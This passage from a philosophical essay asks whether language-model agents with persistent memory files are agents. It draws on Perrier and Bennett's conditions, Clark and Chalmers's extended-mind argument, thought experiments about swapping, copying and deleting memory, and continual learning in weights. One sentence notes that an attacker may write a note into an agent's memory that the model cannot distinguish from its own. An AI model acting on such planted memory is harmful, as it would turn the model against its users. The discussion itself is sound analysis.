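*Always-On Agents* adds that stored state can start to control behaviour without anyone re-examining it. An old summary may override new evidence because the search ranks its vector higher. A summary used for that reason is more like a habit than like one of Bratman's intentions.

### Whether memory leaves the system stateless

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, the paper subtitled *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, hold that none of this changes what the system fundamentally is. They set four conditions that anything must meet before we can call it an agent:

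- We can tell it apart from its surroundings and from other agents.
- It remains the same thing while it runs.
- It remains the same thing from one session to another.
- Its descriptions and actions don't contradict one another.

People meet these conditions through a body and a unified mind. A language model has neither, and keeps no record of its own. Adding stored memory doesn't help, they argue, because it never updates the model, and "memory is just another form of context". The system's behavior still depends on which notes the software happens to retrieve and on their wording, where a slight change can produce a very different result.

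This argument makes two claims that need different answers. The first is that systems with memory behave unreliably. This is an empirical question, as Perrier and Bennett accept, and they propose measuring it. They suggest that an observer should be able to recognise the same agent across sessions from its behaviour. A developer could test this by mixing the logs of several agents and asking someone to sort them by agent. Models may have become less sensitive to wording since early 2025, just as they have become less prone to goal drift.

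The other claim is that a system has no state of its own if the part that changes is a file outside the model. Perrier and Bennett's own examples make this hard to defend. They count corporations among the traditional agents and say that they persist through stable legal practices. A corporation also keeps most of the information about its past in files, which a new director reads to learn about last year's contracts. If records and rules can give a corporation enough continuity to be an agent, a defender of the configured system can ask why a database and a harness couldn't do the same for that system.

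### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the classic argument for counting records as part of a mind. They imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything useful in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, and that Otto therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

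They limit this to records like Otto's notebook, which he always has with him, can search easily and trusts. They also consider requiring that he endorsed each entry in the past. A coding agent's memory file can meet these conditions fairly well. The harness loads it at the start of every session, and the model generally acts on what it reads. The endorsement condition is harder to meet, since a user, another program or an attacker may have written the note, and the model may be unable to tell.

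Otto's case counters the objection that a record can't belong to a system if it is outside the part that does the thinking. But Otto is an agent even without his notebook. If he leaves it on the bus, he still has his tastes and habits, and he wants it back. Clark and Chalmers show how a notebook could extend an existing agent, but they don't show that it could turn something else into one.

Defenders of premise (1) can therefore accept everything Clark and Chalmers say. They think a model without a cumulative history isn't yet an agent and so has no mind or plan for the file to extend. The Otto example is more useful to someone who thinks the repair agent was already acting within its session, because the file would then give an existing agent a longer past.

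### Swapping, copying and deleting

Suppose two coding agents run on the same model. One has looked after a delivery scheduler for a month, and the other a payroll program. Overnight, someone swaps their memory files. In the morning, the agent assigned to the scheduler reads that it has spent a month on payroll and left a change to overtime pay half finished. Because the weights are identical, everything that distinguished the two agents has moved with the files.

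If Otto and a fellow patient swapped notebooks, Otto would go to the wrong appointments but would still be Otto, and he might notice that the handwriting wasn't his. The model can check the notes only against the code in front of it. This supports Perrier and Bennett's point that when agents share a model but have different or overlapping stores, it is unclear whether there are several agents or several views of one. The swap also counts against calling the files mere input, because they determine which work each agent would continue. If the agents ran on different models, the swap would exchange their facts and unfinished tasks, but each agent would keep the skills and tendencies in its weights.

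Copying an agent's memory raises a different problem. Suppose the scheduler agent has decided to replace the time-zone library, and its operator duplicates the memory file and starts two sessions from it. Each session reads that it made the decision, although it was made only once. Both can carry it out, and they may overwrite each other's work unless something coordinates them. Copying a person is a thought experiment. *Can you be selfish without a self?*, a Stanford course page, presents a story about someone whose body has a perfect copy on Mars alongside Anthropic's advice to have one Claude write code and another check it, where the two differ only in their contexts.

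After the split, the two copies share a past that explains what each one does. Premise (1) requires a history of the system's "own", which could mean a history that shaped this system or one that belongs to this system alone. On the first reading, both copies can act. On the second, an agent halfway through a job would stop being an agent when somebody copied a file on another machine, which is hard to believe.

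Deleting the file is the simplest test of whether stored memory makes the system an agent. The scheduler agent would probably suspect the date function again, and it would lose its plan for the library. But in its next session it could still read code, form a new plan and revise it, as the repair agent did without any stored memory. It would lose what it knew and intended, but not obviously its ability to act. Anyone who says the file made it an agent must also say that deleting the file would end its agency and restoring a backup would bring it back.

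*Always-On Agents* also points out that a deleted record can survive in a summary or skill that the software derived from it. The scheduler agent might then avoid the date function because of a rule whose origin nobody can find.

### Learning in the weights

A system could instead learn by changing its weights while in use, which researchers call continual learning. The repair would then change the mechanism that produces the next action. Perrier and Bennett's claim that experience never updates the model would no longer hold, nor would Barandiaran and Almendros's claim that the model's work leaves it unchanged. Swapping two agents' memory files would transfer less of their past, since each agent would keep what it had learned in its weights. Deleting an experience would be much harder, because there would be no single entry to remove.

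Whose history this would be depends on which weights developers updated. If a company trained one shared model on millions of people's sessions, the scheduler repair would make a tiny difference to every future session, including those of users who had never heard of the scheduler. The repair would be part of each session's past in the same way that training is. If each agent had its own small set of adjustable weights on top of the shared ones, the changes to them could come from that agent's work alone. This is much closer to what premise (1) describes, though someone could copy those weights too.

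The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on something new tends to lose some of what it could do before. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), researchers at MIT had a model write its own training examples from a new passage and then update its weights on them. This helped the model answer questions about the passage without rereading it, but its answers about earlier passages got worse as the updates accumulated. *Always-On Agents* still describes agents that adapt mainly by storing and reusing experience, without retraining.

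A file also gives an agent a record it can read, which learning in the weights would not. An agent with a note can read that the date function did not cause the bug last time, check whether that is still true, and tell the user why it is looking elsewhere. An agent that had learned the same lesson only in its weights might open the time-zone code first without knowing why.
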